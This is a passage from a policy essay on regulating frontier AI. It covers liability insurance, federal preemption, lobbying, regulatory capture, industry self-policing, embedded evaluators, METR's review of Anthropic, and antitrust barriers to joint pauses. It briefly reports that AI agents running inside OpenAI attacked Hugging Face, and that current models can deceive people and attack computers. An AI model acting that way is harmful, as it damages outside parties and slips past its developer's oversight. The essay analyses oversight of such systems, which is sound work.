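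Even a clear victory for California would be little evidence that the law can deal with the worst risks. The state knows who attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI can afford to pay for the damage. After a pandemic, the state might not know who was responsible, and the developer at fault might be unable to pay.

### Compulsory insurance

Insurance turns a possible future loss into an annual bill. Without insurance, the developer in the earlier example, with $50 billion in assets, would save only $250 million in expected losses by spending $1 billion on precautions that halve a 1% chance of disaster. If the law required it to buy $200 billion of cover and the insurer priced the risk correctly, the precautions would cut its premium from $2 billion to $1 billion and so pay for themselves.

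The cover therefore has to be much larger than the developer's own assets, and no insurance market offers nearly that much. American nuclear operators have to carry insurance and contribute to a shared pool after a serious accident, and together they can provide about $16 billion. Compulsory insurance would also change less at Alphabet than at a smaller developer, because Alphabet already has far more to lose.

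Trout makes the best case for regulation by insurance. An insurer loses money if it misjudges a client, so it has a reason to insist on precautions. Insurers in other industries have paid for safety research and lobbied for stricter rules. Trout expects the benefit to be greatest for rare catastrophes that hurt outsiders, because customers do little to prevent those and optimistic founders tend to dismiss them.

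One objection to insurance is moral hazard, because a company that has passed its losses to an insurer has less reason to avoid them. Insurance therefore improves safety only if the insurer reduces the danger by more than its cover increases it. Trout acknowledges that insurers have sometimes failed to do this, and have encouraged clients to hide information that could be used against them in court. Nobody has enough data on AI catastrophes to price cover for them, and a single disaster could bankrupt the insurer along with its client. Insurance might also give politicians an excuse not to regulate.

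Trout proposes a narrow insurance mandate. It would cover only catastrophic risks at a few major developers and ban "pure captives", which are insurers that cover only the company that owns them. Ideally, the developers would jointly own a single specialised insurer, so that rival insurers could not win business by underpricing the risk. Because each developer would help pay for the others' accidents, it would want strict inspections of its rivals. But the developers might also agree to inspect one another leniently, so the government would still have to monitor the insurer. None of the laws in the table requires developers to buy insurance.

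### Washington against the states

No federal statute sets safety rules for frontier AI, and the Trump administration has worked harder to stop state laws than to replace them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and an attempt to attach a ban to that year's defence bill also failed (Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026)). President Trump then ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement saying that federal rules already override conflicting state laws.

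The privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor an agency can cancel a state law (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). But legal pressure can weaken a state law without a court ruling. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May, before any court had decided the suits that xAI and the Justice Department had brought against the original.

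The June draft that became the FRONTIER Act would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. The bill introduced in July is narrower and would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. Trahan has since proposed to override only state laws weaker than the federal one. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, she may go ahead without Obernolte, and her new version adds audits of recursive self-improvement.

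Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. To pass a law, they would still need Trump's signature or the votes of many Republicans, because overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each house.

### What the companies ask for

Amodei's proposals have become steadily stricter. In 2025 Anthropic asked for transparency laws. In June 2026 Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, called for something closer to aviation regulation, with compulsory testing and a government power to block unsafe models. His November essay extends that power to training and internal use. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out its five principles for a law:

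1. Developers assess the risks when they begin training a frontier model and when they start using it internally, as well as before release. They also disclose serious incidents.
2. The government, or auditors it approves, tests the models. Officials can block the training, internal use or release of a model that poses an unacceptable risk.
3. Developers admit embedded evaluators to check their safety practices.
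4. A developer waits 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and officials can extend the wait.
5. Models that reach set levels of capability have to meet matching safety and security standards, or officials can stop their training or deployment.

Amodei wants states to remain free to go further in most areas. He also wants companies to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they obeyed every regulation. Some politicians think this is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligent AI outright.

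OpenAI has changed its position on regulation more than once. Altman told the Senate in 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable models, but in 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. In September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. It has also argued that society should build up its "AI resilience", much as road design, seat belts and traffic laws made driving safer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The comparison supports regulation, because carmakers did not fit seat belts to every car until governments required them to.

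Lobbying shows which rules a company will accept when they are about to become law.

| | What it says in public | What it has done about particular bills |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Binding tests, a power to block models, and freedom for states to go further | Supported the California, New York and Illinois transparency laws. In 2024 it asked California to narrow enforcement before harm occurred in a stricter bill, SB 1047, then gave the amended bill cautious support |
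| OpenAI | Mandatory national rules | Opposed SB 1047, arguing that Washington should set the rules. Its lobbyists back provisions of the FRONTIER Act, according to a Washington Examiner report that amuseonx relays |
| Large technology firms generally | One consistent national standard | Lobbied Congress to override state laws |

The last row comes from Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). The industry says that 50 sets of rules would be especially hard on small businesses, an argument the head of one trade association made at a December debate described in Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). EPIC's director, Butler, had already argued in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (2025) that there is no evidence that AI companies can't comply with existing state laws.

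Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, personally helped fund a political group that campaigned against Alex Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. Whichever side has the better policy, both companies' leaders are trying to influence who regulates them.

### Are the rules a trap for competitors?

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator ends up serving the industry it is supposed to control. Leading AI companies can bring this about by shaping the rules to suit themselves or by winning over the people who enforce them.

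The fixed costs of complying with rules can alone hurt small competitors. If compliance costs $50 million a year, it takes 0.06% of revenue at a company with $81 billion in sales but 10% at one with $500 million. A shortage of auditors would make this worse, because a young company can run out of money while it waits for an audit. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, adds that Amodei wants the government to require the tests and audits that Anthropic already carries out, so Anthropic's rivals would bear most of the new cost.

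Karpf also expects the industry to win over embedded evaluators. They would sit beside Anthropic's staff and do similar work, perhaps for a fifth of the pay, so many would eventually apply for jobs there. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron. Bank supervisors can work inside banks, he argues, because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines.

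Exempting smaller developers partly addresses the objection about cost. Anthropic's June proposal covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A new company could grow for years before reaching those limits. The FRONTIER Act would also require a government watchdog to check every year whether there are enough verifiers and whether they are independent.

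Amodei's proposals are a better defence than his sincerity. A company that wanted only protection would ask for one weak national law, a ban on stricter state laws, and immunity for anyone who complied. Amodei rejects the ban and the immunity, and his proposed wait would most set back whichever company was ahead. His November essay also answers some of Karpf's September criticism, because it proposes giving officials the power to stop a model. But it leaves open who would pay the evaluators, and Anthropic could still support weaker wording once Congress starts to negotiate.

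Having no rules would leave the same companies writing their own, so it is better to respond to the risk of capture by being careful about who pays the auditors, how hard it is to become one, and whether compliance protects a company from lawsuits.

### Where law stops working

American and European rules can cover a Chinese company that sells in their markets, but not one that sells only at home. They also cannot recall open models that people have already downloaded. If a 60- to 90-day wait delayed each generation of American models by its full length, a lead of six to 12 months over China would disappear after two to six generations. The actual delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep working with the previous model. Amodei replies that America has time for reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China down. He supports three bills on chip exports, and the latest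 version of one would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China, according to Lau and colleagues.

Officials also need to understand what they are regulating. The June draft would have given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests AI models, $300 million over three years. Anthropic spent that much on research computing about every eight days in the first half of 2026. A regulator can inspect a developer's work without matching its budget, but it needs staff who could get jobs at the developer and choose to work for the regulator instead.

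Lawmaking is slower still. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 but could not fine the maker of a general-purpose model until August 2026. Obernolte and Trahan split their draft into 11 bills because as many as eight committees could claim jurisdiction over it, and by mid-September none had reached the House floor (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In less than six months, Amodei's proposals went from testing models before release to controlling their training. A law that named particular tests would probably be out of date before anyone enforced it, so legislators will have to let officials update the rules and make sure the industry does not write the updates.

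## Can rival companies agree to slow down?

Companies could agree to slow down without a law. They would need common terms that define a breach, a way to verify that each company is complying, and a penalty that outweighs the gain from cheating. The agreement would also have to include every rival that could take the lead while the others waited. If the companies are in an assurance game, where each prefers to be careful as long as it is sure the others will be, verification might be most of what they need.

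### How two other industries policed themselves

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, the American companies that ran reactors had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), because another accident anywhere could have turned the public against all of them. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of the institute *Hostages of Each Other*.

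Every company that operates a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to INPO. About every two years, a team that includes engineers from other companies visits each plant, watches people work and rates the plant. INPO keeps the ratings from the public but shows chief executives how their plants compare with everyone else's. The insurer that the operators jointly own requires INPO membership and charges badly rated plants higher premiums.

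Peer pressure sometimes worked slowly. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut it in 1987, when inspectors learned that control-room staff were sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner a scathing assessment, and the company's two top executives soon left. In the two decades after 1980, the industry's average fell from about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns per reactor a year to less than one. INPO wasn't the only cause, since the government also tightened its rules and every shutdown cost the owner money.

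The chemical industry tried a weaker version. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, Canada's chemical trade association created a programme called Responsible Care. The main American association adopted it in 1988 and required its members to join. Members promised to follow codes on pollution and safety, but they reported on their own progress, and the association did not punish those who did little.

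Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with non-members from 1987 to 1996. They took each plant's emissions from a government register, weighted the chemicals by toxicity, and compared the total with that expected from a plant of the same size in the same line of business. Members improved more slowly than non-members. Companies chose whether to join the association, so this does not prove that the programme made any of them worse, but the study found no sign that it reduced pollution.

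In two papers, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) later found that members' plants released about 16% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants but had roughly two-thirds fewer accidents. The difference makes economic sense because an explosion can destroy the owner's plant, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations had inspectors, a financial penalty and every operator as a member, and it was backed by a regulator that could close a plant. It also had an easier task than AI companies would. Most reactor owners in the 1980s were local monopolies, so a careful operator did not lose customers to a careless one, and nobody was asking them to delay a new product.

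### What AI companies have promised one another

The nearest equivalent to INPO in AI is the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It pays for independent safety research and runs a voluntary information-sharing arrangement. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) reports that the Forum has published very little about this arrangement. The Forum does not rate its members' safety or require them to delay anything.

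OpenAI's charter goes further on paper by promising to help a safety-conscious rival that comes close to AGI instead of competing with it. The promise would typically apply once the rival had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, points out that the charter does not define such a rival or say how to tell that one is close. OpenAI would therefore decide whether a rival was safe enough to help, and it has a commercial reason to say no.

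Open letters are not binding. In 2023, tens of thousands of people signed a Future of Life Institute letter calling for a six-month pause in training, but no developer paused. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) thinks this was because no developer could be confident that the others would follow. A newer letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which Amodei linked to in his September essay, can show support for slowing down, but it also has no inspectors or penalties.

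Amodei proposed three steps in that essay:

1. Each frontier developer admits embedded evaluators, who check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this whatever its rivals did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government help to be legal.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

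He thought a pause would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behaviour from them. Today's models can deceive people and attack computers, so he believes an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk. The essay offers a way to verify an agreement, but he did not say how fast is too fast, so there are no terms to verify.

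On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that developers commit to not crossing common limits until their ability to monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. Altman endorsed the idea, but Pachocki did not say what the first limit should be or when it should apply, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*.

The limits would depend partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) gives OpenAI's results on a fixed sample of its own code, where the logarithm of perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about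 2.7 to 2.5. Pachocki expects that new capabilities may appear at 0.68 to 0.70, or a perplexity of about 2, but he does not know which ones and is not proposing that range as the limit.

A limit on perplexity is easier to check than a phrase such as "significant lead", but Exame describes two weaknesses. Developers use different data, so their scores are not comparable unless all their models take the same secret test. Training after pretraining can also make a model more capable without changing the perplexity measured in pretraining, so a company could respect the limit while reinforcement learning made its models more dangerous. For this reason, Pachocki wants to combine perplexity with other measures.

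The White House accord has the widest membership. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it on 29 September and promised to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. According to the Associated Press, it also covers internal controls and a board committee. It is voluntary, no court can enforce it, and it does not limit how fast anyone develops AI.

| Arrangement | What does it require? | Who checks? | What is the penalty? | Which rivals are missing? |
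|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Meeting operating standards | Visiting engineers from other companies | Dearer insurance, embarrassment, trouble with the regulator | None |
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | Following safety and pollution codes | The members themselves | None in practice | Companies outside the association |
| Frontier Model Forum | Nothing that slows development | Nobody | None | xAI and Chinese developers |
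| OpenAI's charter | Helping a safe rival that is near AGI | OpenAI | None | It binds only OpenAI |
| Amodei's plan | Evaluators now, limits on pace later | Embedded evaluators | Damage to reputation | Meta and Chinese developers |
| Pachocki's proposal | Staying within a limit nobody has set | Undecided | None so far | No company has made it binding |
| White House accord | Outside auditors and internal controls | Auditors | None in law | Chinese developers |

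### Embedded evaluators

A company could cheat on a pacing agreement with models it never released. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing finished models could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because that problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo wanted to become an embedded evaluator when it published this, and has since become one. But the attack supports its argument, because the agents responsible were running inside OpenAI.

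Anthropic and OpenAI have both given outsiders access, on different terms. The table compares one agreement at each company, drawing on UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six, for four months |
| Access | Laptops, offices and tools much like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, records and researchers |
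| Conversations with employees | Anthropic encourages employees to talk to METR as they would to colleagues | Apollo cannot publish what it learns from them unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| What can the company ask to remove? | Narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion |
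| Can the evaluator explain what removals mean for its findings? | Yes, without revealing the removed information | Yes |

OpenAI also signed agreements with METR, Goodfire and Transluce on 16 November. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but judged that the terms broke Altman's promise to match Anthropic's employee-level access. OpenAI calls this a first phase, so it may still expand the terms. METR's work includes looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Because METR now works with both OpenAI and Anthropic, it could eventually apply the same measurements to both, as a pacing agreement would require.

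Some evaluators have other business with the company they assess. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and pays it directly, although the two already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators wrote in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not own shares in the company. Accenture could meet this looser condition while still hoping to sell more Claude projects.

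METR accepts no payment from developers, though they give it free use of their models. It raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it does not depend on any one developer to stay open. Its security matters more as it learns more secrets. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had not reached sensitive information.

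### METR's review of Anthropic

On 5 November METR published a review of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic arranged the review before it began the embedded scheme, but the review shows what an evaluator with deep access can learn.

From 12 August to 29 October, METR examined test scores for unreleased models, records of computing use and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 key employees, according to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Its main evidence was an index that combines Anthropic's scores on many tests. Since October 2025, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Based on all the evidence, METR estimated the speed-up at about two times and said that 1.3 or three times would not surprise it.

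METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI use, mostly to assist human researchers, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR saw nothing likely to stop further progress within 12 months, but it had changed its view of the possible obstacles several times during the review.

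The estimate could be too high. The index covers well-specified tasks, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the past year look faster by comparison. METR gave almost no weight to a more dramatic figure from informal polls, in which staff said the best internal model made them around 12 times as productive.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR wrote a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, but said the full version would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). Any pacing agreement would face this difficulty, because rivals may be able to use the evidence that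 a company is moving fast to speed up their own work.

The public therefore has to trust METR, and METR's record of criticizing Anthropic's reports makes that easier. In May, METR (2026) said publicly that a section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. In November, METR said the company's public August report had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

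The width of METR's interval also limits what an agreement could enforce. Suppose companies agreed to return to the pace of early 2025. The index would detect a company moving at 1.9 times that pace, since the bottom of the range is 1.5. If a company moved at 1.2 times the agreed pace and the margins were proportionally the same, the range would run from about 0.95 to 1.8. That includes the agreed pace, so the company could plausibly deny cheating. METR also needed a year of data, and by then the company would already have benefited from cheating.

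### The antitrust problem

American law may forbid an effective agreement. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most cooperation between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits for competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds, including price-fixing and agreements to limit output, as illegal *per se*, regardless of the justification. A joint pause closely resembles an agreement to limit output.

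Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, applies this to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the scheme, when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses and tells the other developers, who pause work on similar models until somebody fixes the problem. The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pauses.

| Kind of cooperation | Legal risk | Reason |
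|---|---|---|
| One company pauses by itself | Low | There is no agreement |
| Companies share safety methods or test one another's models | Usually modest | Courts would probably weigh the benefits, but unreleased models involve more commercial secrets |
| Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which can trigger pauses | Uncertain | One company's failed test still stops another company's work |
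| Companies sign a pact to pause together | High | A court could treat it as a limit on output |
| A law requires them all to pause | Very low | Obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models they had already released. Felstead suggests they may have left out unreleased models because they feared regulators.

A pause needs common terms, verification and penalties to work, but these would also help a prosecutor prove that the companies had made an illegal agreement. Companies could not count on safety as a defence. In 1978 an association of engineers argued before the Supreme Court that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings, and the court rejected this as an attack on the Sherman Act itself. A judge might be more sympathetic to a safety argument about AI, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people outside the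 market. But a company would have to risk years of litigation and triple damages to test that argument, and state attorneys general could sue even if the federal government approved the agreement.

The law is suspicious for good reasons. Frontier developers are spending more on computing than their businesses earn, so a joint pause would save them a great deal of money, and customers would wait longer for better products. Companies could use a safety agreement to hide an ordinary cartel. Felstead therefore wants narrow protection, and describes several ways to provide it:

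- **Joint research law.** The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already guarantees the rule of reason for joint research and can limit damages to the actual loss. It excludes agreements that restrict output. Congress could allow temporary, reviewable pauses in response to a specific danger.
- **An exemption for sharing warnings.** A 2015 law lets companies exchange information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law. A similar exemption for AI would help with incident reports but not with pauses.
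- **Official guidelines.** The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and later opened an inquiry into replacing them. New ones could say when the agencies would tolerate a pause, but they would not bind the states.
- **A ruling on one plan.** Companies can ask the Justice Department how it would treat a particular proposal. This needs no new law, only a group of companies willing to show the government a detailed plan.

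Guidelines would probably be enough to let companies share safety research, but a pause with penalties would require Congress to change the law or order the pause itself.

### Meta, China and the two governments

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported Amodei's September call, while Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with it, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Nvidia sells most of the chips that a slowdown would leave idle. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down together and pointed to Meta's delay of a Muse model, according to a September report by ETV Bharat. If he means that each company should decide for itself, Meta could speed up while the others paused. Meta has more to gain from this than the leaders do, because it is trying to catch up.

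China's state-run Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb Chinese AI and protect American dominance, as quoted by Alberto in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. The Indian Express listed no Chinese developer among the plan's supporters. Amodei also wants tighter controls on chip exports, so Beijing has some reason to see his plan as an attempt to contain China.

The kind of limit could matter as much as the politics. A limit on how fast developers may improve would preserve the current leaders' advantage, so Washington should prefer it. Beijing should prefer a cap on capability, which Pachocki proposes, because American companies would reach the cap first and Chinese ones could catch up while they waited. The two governments could combine the limits, but they would first have to agree on how far apart their companies are.

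Although Trump opposes a slowdown, his government has agreed to talk to China's about AI. After he met Xi Jinping in September, Washington announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Beijing calls the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November.

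An incident channel does not limit anyone's training, but nuclear arms talks also began modestly. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 and signed their first treaty limiting nuclear arms in 1972. They could verify that treaty by counting missile silos in satellite images. Satellite images can also reveal a large data centre, but they cannot show whether its chips are training a new model or running an existing one for customers, so an AI treaty would need inspectors inside the buildings or checks built into the chips.
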